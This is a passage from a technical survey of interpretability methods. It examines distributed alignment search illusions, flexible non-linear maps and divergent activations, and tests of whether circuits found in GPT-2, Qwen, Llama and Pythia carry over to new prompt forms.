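Makelov and colleagues also ran the search after replacing the block's weights with random ones, and added the effect of the swap to the block's real output. The direction they found removed even more of the preference. Such a direction seems to depend on the block's position between the heads that write the order of the names and those that read it, and hardly at all on what the block has learned. They expect similar directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. Using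 100 directions instead of one didn't help. The effect was 62%, but it fell to 17% when they separated the disconnected parts from the rest.

### Is it an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good explanations. Its example is a toy network from Makelov et al.'s paper that copies its input to the first and third of three hidden numbers and leaves the second at 0. The network's output, twice the second number plus the third, always equals the input.

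With input 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping the third number changes the output to 5. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two instead makes the hidden numbers 3, 2 and 1, and the output is again 5. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the real carrier of the input and the diagonal as the illusion. But if we take the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), and remove the part that doesn't affect the output, we get (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter direction gives an output of only 1.8, so the real carrier loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

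This result depends on the length of the direction. The test in the original paper swaps the subspace that the remaining part spans, which means stretching that part back to length 1. The reply predicts that this will make the loss worse, but in this network the output becomes 5 and the full effect returns. The same happens with the diagonal, because the two directions are identical once the ignored parts are removed. Without stretching, the diagonal retains more of its effect (40%) than the third number (20%). The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without stretching. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden numbers exchanges the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such an exchange would require mixing the activity of an MLP block with that of the residual stream.

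In their reply, Wu and colleagues also dispute using the share of the preference removed as the measure of success. The direction in the MLP block removed 47% of the preference but changed the answer as predicted in only 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 does the task correctly in more than 90%. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any structure. They note that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of the preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components usually share the work, so three components with this effect would together change the answer even if one alone does not.

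Both groups conclude that this MLP block probably doesn't store the order of the names. They disagree about whether the direction found by the search could mislead a careful researcher. Anyone who checked its IIA of 4.2% would have rejected it, but someone who looked only at the 47% might have accepted it. Checking IIA would not catch every misleading direction, however. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, swaps in MLP blocks often did change the answer.

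Wu and colleagues reject that experiment because it trained and scored each direction on the same single pair of facts. The search could succeed by finding a direction for "return the source's answer", which probably wouldn't work for other facts. A transfer test would be a good control for this kind of overfitting, but it was a weak one for the sentences about John and Mary, where the direction had already worked on new names and a new template.

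A more specific check is to find which components write to a direction. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found that only the heads already known to detect the order of the names write that order to the learned direction. They also computed the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. The reply's search is consistent with this: IIA rises from about 11% before layer 8 to about 69% after it, and reaches 48% at the output of that layer's attention heads alone. These results are much better evidence than the direction's score alone, because they link the direction to components that produce and use the variable on ordinary prompts.

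### When a part does more than the whole

In the two-number example, swapping the diagonal has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this comparison as a general control. Swapping the whole vector involves no search, so its effect comes entirely from what the network computes at that place.

They prove that when a vector is divided into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the answer the opposite way. In the example, the rest is the other diagonal, along which the first number rises while the second falls. Swapping it would move the base to (0, −1). If the answer depends linearly on the second number, the two diagonals have effects of 1 and −1, which add up to the whole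 vector's effect of 0.

The possible excess depends on the angle θ between the average change in activity from base to source and the direction to which the answer is most sensitive. When all pairs share that sensitive direction,

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole vector}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This gives 1.21 at 45 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. The dormant pathway is the extreme case of 90 degrees, where the whole vector has no effect but a single direction still does.

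DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability of the predicted answer and so favours larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error that penalises any difference from the effect of replacing the whole input. They tested fourteen models at the last vector before the output, where swapping the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. The directions learned with cross-entropy had far larger effects than this, and changing only the training objective brought the effects close to it. Earlier in the network, cross-entropy also produced effects at places where swapping the whole vector had no significant effect, mostly by changing where later attention heads attend.

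These places are in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as the safer location. Following their advice lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

The excess is not ordinary overfitting either, because it appeared on all 100 test pairs in a task about the languages of cities. On each pair, swapping the direction found with cross-entropy in a Llama model had a larger effect than swapping the whole input. IIA can hide this because it counts an answer as correct whether the swap barely flips it or moves the log odds far more than the source input would. Researchers should therefore record the change in the log odds of the two answers along with IIA.

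Comparing a swap along a learned direction with a swap of the whole vector can reveal an inflated effect only on pairs where both swaps should give the same answer. This is true throughout Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, where the predicted answer is always the source's own answer. It is also true of the pricing pair with amounts of 1.00 and 4.00, where both swaps should give Yes. It is not true of the pair with amounts of 1.00 and 9.00, where the source's answer is No but swapping only the lower-bound comparison should give Yes. A learned direction should therefore do better than the whole vector on that pair.

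### Maps that do the computation themselves

DAS can only rotate the activity, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more flexible maps, as long as they can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, one can align any causal model perfectly with any network. The proof requires five assumptions:

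- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer gives different activity for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the variables of the causal model.
- The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, the activity then works as a label for the input. A sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the label and compute the value of any variable. After the swap, it can produce activity that leads to the required answer, even if the network never computes the variable.

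In the pricing task, for example, suppose a network stores only the amount and the lower bound at some place, and does all the comparing later. A map could convert the amount into two coordinates, the side of the lower bound it lies on and its distance from that bound. With the bracket 2.51 to 5.51, an amount of 1.00 becomes "below, 1.51". If the source amount is 9.00, swapping the side gives "above, 1.51", which the map converts back into 2.51 + 1.51 = 4.02. The network then answers Yes, as the causal model predicts. Except when an amount is exactly 2.51, this map would have a perfect IIA for that bracket, even on the pairs that distinguish the comparison from the raw amount. But the map makes the comparison, which the network hasn't yet made at that place. No rotation could do this, because the side a number lies on isn't a linear function of the number.

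#### What happened with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested how far this holds in practice, using small reversible neural networks as maps. In one task, a network receives four objects and must classify whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. With the most flexible map, IIA exceeded 80% in an untrained network, compared with about 50% for guessing. The choice of map also affected where the causal models appeared to fit. With rotations, two of them fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier layers, but with flexible maps this difference disappeared.

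They then aligned Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters with a causal model for sentences like those about John and Mary. The flexible maps had near-perfect IIA in untrained models of every size, and could also align the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A rotation came close only once the model was fully trained. These results go beyond the theorem because the theorem assumes a network that does the task.

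The search didn't always succeed. For a causal model that copies the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small, since information about that object seems to be present in the network.

#### Can generalisation answer the objection?

All these scores come from held-out examples with the same structure as the training examples, so none of them comes from a transfer test.

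Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. The map needs perfect information about the network and its activity, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. The reply to Makelov and colleagues similarly treats success on other facts as evidence for a more interesting causal model.

Philosophers have raised a similar objection in triviality arguments, which hold that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the definition of implementation is loose enough. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard argue for examining implementation in connection with generalisation and prediction. By that standard, a map that reproduces only the cases used to build it would explain little, however high its score.

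Testing generalisation is a good way to rule out maps that work like a lookup table. For example, the false match that the search found in the untrained version of Alpaca disappeared when the prompts changed. The test is less effective against a map that has learned a general rule. The map in the pricing example would work with any wording for which the network stores the amount and the lower bound in the same way. It would pass a transfer test with new prefixes, even though the network makes no comparison at that location.

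Restricting the map to rotations excludes this case but may miss variables that the network stores along a curve. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and nobody has a principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. A practical compromise is to report IIA for several maps, from rotations to the most flexible one, and to run each on an untrained network too. If a flexible map scores 0.95 on the trained network and 0.93 on the untrained one, the first score is almost no evidence of what the network has learned. The same problem affects the competition entry that improved its scores by replacing the rotation with non-linear functions, since the improvement could come from a better description of the model or from a more powerful map.

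### Activity that no prompt produces

A swap combines part of one vector with part of another, and the result may be unlike any vector the network produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this happens with three common methods: DAS, sparse autoencoders and swaps along the average difference between two groups of prompts. For every method, the Earth Mover's Distance (the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another) was larger between altered and natural activity than between two samples of natural activity. This was true even of simple single-direction swaps that changed the model's behaviour accurately.

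Some of this divergence is harmless. In the two-number example, the natural points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Moving the base from (−1, 0) to (7, 0) changes nothing because no later layer reads the first number, but moving it to (0, 1) is harmful because this activates the dormant pathway. The harmless point is 6 units from the nearest natural point and the harmful one is only about 1.4, so we can't determine which divergence is harmful from distance alone.

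Checking the size of the altered vector doesn't help much either. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that a swap along perpendicular directions always leaves the vector on the sphere whose diameter runs from the base to the source. The point (0, 1) is therefore exactly as far from the midpoint as the base and the source are. To notice that it is unusual, researchers have to examine the directions in which natural activity varies, and then check whether later layers respond to the other directions.

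*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes one remedy, which is to add a term to the training objective that keeps altered activity close to natural activity. This should steer the search away from some dormant pathways. But training then partly produces the small distance between altered and natural activity on the discovery prompts, so researchers should measure that distance again on the test prompts.

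The natural activity used for comparison should come from the same context as the base. In the earlier example where one direction had different values in the two wordings, a value copied from the original wording is normal for the source but far outside the base's range. This divergence can also make a good explanation fail the test.

### What each control detects

The next table lists the controls together with artefacts that each could miss.

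| Control | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation with the same number of directions | Effects that any swap of this size would have | Anything that the search creates |
| Same search in an untrained network | A search or map that can create a match by itself | Dormant pathways that exist only after training |
| Random weights in one block of the trained network | Directions that depend on the block's place and not on what it learned | Artefacts that depend on the block's trained weights |
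| Rotations instead of flexible maps | Maps that compute the variable themselves | Dormant pathways |
| Swap of the whole vector | Effects that this place doesn't have on ordinary prompts | Inflated effects on pairs where the predicted answer is not the source's |
| Removing directions that later layers ignore | Swaps that depend on disconnected activity | Cases where nobody knows what later layers read |
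| Tracing the components that write to a direction | Directions that receive no relevant signal on ordinary prompts | Signals from components that nobody has examined |
| Distance from natural activity | Altered vectors unlike those from real prompts | Whether the difference affects the answer |
| Transfer to new contexts | Matches fitted to the discovery prompts | Artefacts that rely on something the old and new contexts share |

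A transfer test is a better control when the new contexts disturb the conditions the artefact relies on. The diagonal swap in the two-number example works in every context where the first number differs between base and source and the second stays at 0. Adding a hundred harmless prefixes may leave both conditions in place. If another context makes the first number the same in both prompts, the swap does nothing and IIA falls.

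Whether a pathway is dormant also depends on the prompts. A direction that stays at 0 on plain pricing prompts could become active when the text contains a second price, and the model might then use it to distinguish the two prices. Results from the discovery prompts may not hold on the test prompts, so researchers should repeat the whole-vector swap and the tracing of components on the test prompts.

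## Testing whether a circuit carries over to new prompt forms

Researchers can test an alignment by counting how often its causal model correctly predicts the answer after a swap. Circuits often have no such model, so researchers measure faithfulness instead, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. A transfer test therefore compares the circuit with the full model on the new prompts. Disabling the rest of the network to make this comparison can create artefacts.

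### The steps of the test

1. Find the circuit on the discovery prompts. Then fix its connections, the way of disabling everything else and the measure of success.
2. Run the full model on the new prompt form, or *variant*, and check that it still does the task.
3. Score the unchanged circuit on the variant.
4. Search for a circuit of the same size on the variant and score it on the same test prompts.
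5. Compare the connections of the two circuits.

Step 4 refits the circuit by running the search again on the variant, with the circuit size unchanged. As with alignments, the refitted score helps explain a low score in step 3. If the refitted circuit scores higher than the old one, the old circuit lacks something that matters on the variant. Otherwise, the low score shows only that the search can't find a better circuit of that size there.

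Different tests of whether a circuit carries over to a new prompt form can give conflicting results. The circuit may have the same components on the new prompts, but those components may do different things. Even if they do the same things, the circuit may no longer reproduce the model's behavior.

| What stays the same | How to test it | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Components and connections | Measure the overlap between the old and new circuits | Unrelated tasks can share components |
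| Function of the components | Compare what the attention heads attend to, or swap their activity between old and new prompts | The circuit as a whole can still behave differently from the model |
| Behaviour | Measure the faithfulness of the unchanged circuit | Circuits with different connections can behave alike |

The same connections can have opposite effects on two prompts. In a study of variance in circuit discovery, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one sentence and tried to use it to make plural verbs more likely in another, but the model favoured singular verbs.

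### The name circuit in GPT-2

Nainani and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024, using GPT-2 small and the sentences about John and Mary. Earlier researchers had described the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. This algorithm should fail on the new prompts. One variant adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. The other also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times. The table shows the average gap between the log probabilities of Mary and John, with its ratio to the full model's gap in brackets.

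| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 (0.895) | – |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 (1.285) | 1.621 (0.77) |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 (2.586) | 0.974 (0.79) |

GPT-2 still favors Mary on both variants, but less strongly with each extra mention. The original circuit doesn't reproduce this decline, and its score rises between two mentions and three. With three mentions, the average scores correspond to odds of about 3 to 1 for Mary in the full model and 24 to 1 in the circuit.

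The ideal faithfulness ratio is 1, because the circuit is supposed to reproduce what GPT-2 does, including its uncertainty. A ratio of 2.586 means the circuit solves the task much better than the model does, which makes it a poor explanation of how the model solves it.

#### How disabling the other paths gave away the answer

The circuit's high score comes from the way researchers disable the rest of the network:

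1. In the original sentences, only John occurs twice. Certain attention heads detect this at John's second mention. Paths from other words into these heads hardly affect the answer, so the circuit leaves them out.
2. To evaluate the circuit, researchers apply mean ablation to every path outside it.
3. In the new sentences, Mary has a second mention too. In the full model, the same heads detect both repetitions. In the circuit, mean ablation removes the signal from Mary's second mention, and only John's gets through.
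4. Other heads, called inhibition heads, reduce attention to whichever name the first group detected as repeated. In the circuit, that is always John.
5. The heads that copy a name to the output then choose Mary.

The paper calls this S2 Hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject (John). To find that mention in each sentence, the evaluation code needs the giver's name, which is always the wrong completion, so the label reveals the answer. Defining locations by role is often sensible when new text shifts the token positions, but it can leak the right answer if identifying the role depends on that answer.

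The attention patterns support this account. In the full model, one inhibition head in layer 8 attends about equally to the second mentions of John and Mary, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to John as to Mary. Two inhibition heads in layer 7 already favour John in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 still tends to answer correctly.

#### What the new circuits had in common with the old one

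Nearly all the heads kept their function. Restoring the paths from Mary's extra mentions brought the circuit's score down towards the model's. This took 10 additional connections for the sentences with two mentions and 20 for those with three. Both new circuits contain all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original, which make up 92% of the connections in the two-mention circuit and 85% in the three-mention circuit.

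These percentages are high partly because the authors built the new circuits by adding to the old one. But they also measured the effect of every head in GPT-2 on the new prompts, and the strongest candidates for each role were already in the circuit. This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap alone.

The paper concludes that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads and their functions, but not for the unchanged circuit's behaviour. Nor is it fair for the algorithm of discarding repeated names, because GPT-2 has to choose between two repeated names. The choice seems to depend partly on their order. Both the model and the new circuit do better when Mary comes first, and a head in layer 2 attends mostly to whichever name came first. The average score of 2.118 therefore combines two name orders on which the model performs differently.

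Rai and colleagues later tested GPT-2 on similar sentences, with the added remark that Mary was on the phone, and found no such excess. A circuit found on the plain sentences had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the sentences with the remark, close to the 0.56 of a circuit found on the sentences with the remark. Their circuits don't distinguish token positions, so a connection that carries information about the repetition of John's name also carries it for Mary's. This probably explains much of the difference from the earlier result, although Rai and colleagues also disabled components differently, by inserting activity from a contrasting prompt.

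### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues' main experiment gives a better idea of how often circuits carry over. It covers 32 variants of four tasks: completing the sentences about John and Mary, finding the object in a box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence of names. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it does reasonably well.

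For each variant, the researchers searched for a circuit on 600 prompts, using edge attribution patching, and kept the top 5% of connections. They scored the circuit on 200 other prompts of the same variant and on the test prompts of related variants. If *F<sub>j</sub>*(*C*) is the faithfulness of circuit *C* on variant *j*, the shortfall of variant *i*'s circuit there is

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = F_j(C_j) - F_j(C_i)$$

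A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a *noise floor*, which estimates how much the choice of test prompts alone could change the score. The researchers found each variant's floor by resampling its test prompts twice, scoring the variant's own circuit on both samples and recording the difference. They did this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 0.056. For each pair, they used the larger of the two variants' floors. They excluded one pair because its floor was about 1.22, which no plausible shortfall could exceed.

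| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but few failed in both. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded. These totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred in both directions.

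One of the largest failures involved Qwen and lists of eight boxes. A circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.80 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth box, a fall of 0.53. A circuit found on the eighth-box questions scored 0.93 on them, 0.66 higher than the first-box circuit. The paper's text describes the first-box circuit's score as falling from 0.93, but in the detailed results that figure is the eighth-box circuit's score on its own prompts.

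#### What counts as a failure

In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, which passes because only a shortfall counts as a failure. The GPT-2 name circuit would also pass with its score of 1.285, since the circuit found on that variant scored only 0.77. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight objects passed with a score of 1.98 on lists of two. Qwen answers only 68% of the two-object prompts correctly, so a small denominator may account for part of the excess. Even so, a circuit with almost twice the model's effect is not a faithful account of the model.

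The criterion can also reject a circuit that matches the model well. On questions about the third box, Qwen's eighth-box circuit scored 0.96, while the third-box circuit scored 1.08. The eighth-box circuit is closer to the full model, but the criterion rejects it because its score is 0.12 lower. A better criterion would compare how far each circuit's score is from 1.

The criterion also doesn't measure how large a failure is. On the addition task, the noise floors are so low that a shortfall of about 0.03 can count as a failure, although no borrowed circuit scored below 0.90. On the noisiest box variant, a shortfall of 0.20 could pass. Researchers could avoid this by first deciding how large a shortfall would matter, then checking whether the data rule it out.

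The floor also leaves out noise from the choice of discovery prompts, because only the test prompts are resampled. Some of the smaller failures could therefore come from variation in the search.

#### The pairs that failed in both directions

In the next table, each cell with two scores gives the variant's own circuit first and the borrowed circuit second.

| Model | Variants A and B | Scores on A | Scores on B | Overlap |
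|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names, letters | 0.73, 0.60 | 0.83, 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Qwen | Names, letters | 0.93, 0.66 | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Llama | Names, letters | 0.90, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Llama | Three people, added remark | 0.98, 0.73 | 0.98, 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Qwen | Third box, eighth box | 1.08, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Fourth box, eighth box | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.63 | 0.48 |
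| Llama | First box, eighth box | 0.97, 0.79 | 0.91, 0.52 | 0.45 |

The change from names to letters is the only one that failed in both directions in all three models, so it is probably the best evidence of a real difference in mechanism. Rai and colleagues classify it as a change of subject matter, but it changes more than the vocabulary. The new sentences use "Person X" and "Person Y" and end with "gave a drink to Person". By then, "Person" has already appeared several times, each time followed by a letter, and a model could use this pattern to find candidate answers. Replacing the original names with unusual single-token names instead would help separate the effect of vocabulary from that of the repeated word.

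One-way transfers are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two different mechanisms partly overlap. Circuit size is another possible cause. On their copying task, Makou and colleagues found that circuits from rarer tokens had 92% accuracy on common tokens in the largest Pythia model, while circuits from common tokens had 72% accuracy on rarer ones. The circuits from rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits from common tokens. Size can't explain the one-way transfers among the 136 pairs, because all those circuits have 5% of the connections. Still, the copying results are a reason to fix circuit size before comparing directions.

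### How to read connection overlap

A Jaccard index should again be compared with the overlap between two searches on the same kind of prompt. In Rai and colleagues' experiment, circuits from separate halves of the same variant had an average index of 0.58, compared with an expected 0.026 for two random circuits of that size. The median index was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.54 for those that transferred both ways. Overlap therefore didn't distinguish one-way from two-way transfers.

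The index can be even more misleading for individual pairs. Llama's circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three have an index of only 0.36, yet on each variant the two circuits have the same faithfulness to two decimal places. The circuits for names and letters have a slightly higher index (0.38), but each fails on the other's variant.

A new sample of prompts can change a circuit as much as new wording does. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that rate texts. On one task, rewording the instruction for Qwen2.5 7B produced a circuit that overlapped 74.9% with the original. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped 65–70%, so there is no sign that the new wording changed the circuit. Makou and colleagues found much lower overlap in the largest Pythia model, but changing how common the prompts' tokens were hardly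 affected it. The overlap index was 0.385 for two searches with equally common tokens and 0.366 for searches with tokens of different frequency.

#### Testing the connections that differ

A direct way to check whether such differences matter is to test the connections that differ between the circuits. Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all of a model's circuits. They then added the connections specific to one frequency group and measured how much accuracy improved on each group. The improvement on the other groups was 81% to 97% as large as on the group that the connections came from. Adding the same number of random connections improved accuracy by only 1% to 3%. The added connections therefore help with copying in general, largely regardless of how common the tokens are.

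The original group still had a small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This may be an artefact of disabling the other connections by inserting activity from a corrupted prompt. Setting that activity to zero instead reduced the advantage to at most 0.012, and using averages made it statistically insignificant. The zeroing result alone would not be convincing, because zeroing left the larger models barely able to do the task. But a difference that appears with only one way of disabling connections is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

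Researchers also have to decide what to disable. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any of them. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit scored this way could seem to carry over because of connections that don't belong to it.

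When a test finds no difference, it helps to know that it would have detected one if it existed. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. In six of the trained models, they first confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuit search and the transfer test then detected the difference in all six.

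### Components that every task uses

High overlap can be as misleading as low overlap, because some components are necessary for almost anything a model does. Li and Subramani (2026) studied this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They made a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task from the 10% of components with the highest scores. They then built the overall circuit for each task from every component that appeared in at least half of the task's 1,000 circuits.

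They measured two properties. A circuit is *consistent* if the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and *specific* if disabling it harms performance on its own task more than disabling another task's circuit would. The table shows their results with edge attribution patching.

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
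| Extra loss of accuracy from disabling the task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and blocks are consistent across prompts, but they aren't specific to one task. Disabling the circuit for logic harms addition about as much as disabling the circuit for addition does. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appear from one prompt to the next. The results were similar with a second search method, and when the researchers replaced activity with its average instead of setting it to zero.

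In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text. Such components would appear in the circuits for two forms of the same prompt even if the model solved the two forms differently. The circuits lacked specificity to their tasks, with addition a partial exception. Disabling the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

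A transfer study that reports shared heads and blocks should include an unrelated task as a control. If two variants of a task have an overlap of 0.60 and two unrelated tasks have 0.56, the 0.60 is little evidence that the variants share a mechanism specific to that task. The reuse of all 26 heads in the GPT-2 name circuit is less likely to be generic overlap, because that circuit contains no MLP blocks and researchers have identified what each head does. For neurons, low overlap between two variants could simply reflect the usual variation between prompts, so the study should compare it with the overlap between two sets of prompts from the same variant.

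Researchers need to search the old and new prompts with the same method, because a change of method could easily affect the circuits more than the change of prompts does. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits for the same task with an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the circuits that edge attribution patching alone found for different tasks had an index of 0.56.

### One circuit for two mechanisms

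Researchers might try to get a more general circuit by including many prompt forms in the search. An experiment by Rai and colleagues suggests that this can produce a circuit that works on every form without revealing a common mechanism. They mixed 300 prompts from one task with 300 from another and searched for a single circuit. The faithfulness scores for addition and the box task in Llama were:

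| Circuit found on | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. It is largely a union of the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% occur in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. Llama has roughly a million connections in this analysis, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000, which is easily enough for two mechanisms.

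With the same search method, the pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair. With an older version of the method, it held for seven of nine, and in one of the exceptions the mixed circuit worked for addition but hardly at all for boxes (0.08). The two tasks don't need equal shares of the prompts. In GPT-2, sentences about John and Mary made up 30% of one mixture, and the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful as one found on those sentences alone.

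If researchers search for a circuit using several prompt forms, a high score on those same forms doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for all of them. They learn more by searching on one form and testing on another. If they want a single circuit for several forms, they should also find a circuit for each form and check whether each one works on the other forms.

### Grouping prompts before the search

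Testing one form against another requires researchers to know which forms to separate. Rai and colleagues propose a method that looks for groups of prompts automatically:

1. Estimate the importance of every connection for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
3. Compress these sets into 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data that vary in many ways at once.
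4. Group prompts with similar numbers.
5. Search for one circuit in each group, and score every circuit on all the test prompts.

The groups are only hypotheses about mechanisms. As a control, the researchers randomly divided the same prompts into the same number of groups, with the same sizes. They needed this control because any set of circuits will differ somewhat, and some will fit certain prompts better by chance.

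The method worked well on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. In GPT-2, the circuits for repeated sequences were highly faithful on sequences and had almost no effect on the sentences about John and Mary. The circuits for the John and Mary sentences showed the opposite pattern. Circuits from the random groups did not divide by task in this way.

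Within a single task, the results were mixed. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, the groups largely matched the variants: all the sentences about John and Mary, and 87% to 99% of the box prompts, fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected from random grouping. But the circuits from these groups divided the variants clearly in only four of the seven cases, and weakly in one more. Random groups produced a division in two of the seven cases. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

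These results also depended on the researchers giving the algorithm the number of variants, which they wouldn't know for an unfamiliar set of prompts. When the algorithm chose the number of groups itself, it typically made ten where there were only two or three variants.

Even groups that match the variants perfectly may not correspond to different mechanisms. In Llama, the method completely separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, although the circuit for each works equally well on the other's prompts. The method can evidently pick up a difference in form that doesn't affect how well a circuit carries over. A group is worth treating as a separate mechanism only if its circuit fails on the other groups more clearly than circuits from random groups do. Researchers could also group prompts by whether swaps succeed on them, which uses the results of interventions directly.

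### Circuits that carried over

In some cases the functional evidence for transfer is strong. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit that makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the dog runs" and "the dogs run". The study swapped the activity of the circuit's components between sentence templates to test whether activity from one template could control the verb in another. This worked about as well as swapping within a template. Swapping between templates, like pairing base and source prompts from different contexts, is a stricter test than scoring the circuit on each template separately. The circuit also worked for 36 new pairs of verb forms.

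There were two exceptions. Activity from the other templates worked in the simplest one, but activity from the simplest one didn't work in the others. The circuit also failed when an adverb came just before the verb, although it worked with most other changes to the same template. An adverb changes neither the subject nor the right verb form, so a full account of agreement should cover it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the circuit controls agreement in the tested templates, except when an adverb comes just before the verb or when activity from the simplest template is used in the others.

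*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) applies circuits to a more practical task, answering questions with words taken from a document. The study looks for two circuits from the start, one for answers that come only from the document and one for answers that come only from the model's memory. This avoids merging two likely mechanisms into one circuit. A few attention heads from the circuits were also useful for tracing an answer to its place in the document and for steering the model towards the document's content.

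These uses are good evidence that the heads help read answers from a document, but they don't test whether the whole circuit remains faithful when the question or the document takes another form. Such a test would also have to establish whether each answer comes from the document or from the model's memory, because a circuit for reading the document should fail on prompts where the model relies on memory. If a document says that Paris is the capital of France, the model could get the right answer from either source. Researchers could find out which one it used by changing the document to name another city and checking whether the answer changes too.

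## Finding the prompts on which an explanation fails

Some failures on new prompts help show where an explanation stops applying, such as when a circuit for reading documents fails on questions the model answers from memory. Other failures have more ordinary causes, such as a shifted token position or a new answer word. Researchers need to know the cause before they revise or abandon an explanation.

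### Why a transfer test fails

The table lists five possible causes, roughly in order of how cheap they are to check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer does the task | Run it on the new prompts without any swap | Low task accuracy, but a normal IIA on prompts that the model still answers correctly |
| Only the answer format changed | Read the answers after the swap | The right comparison in unexpected words, or a low IIA in the last layers only |
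| The variable moved | Score the unchanged rotation at other positions and layers | The IIA recovers at one of them |
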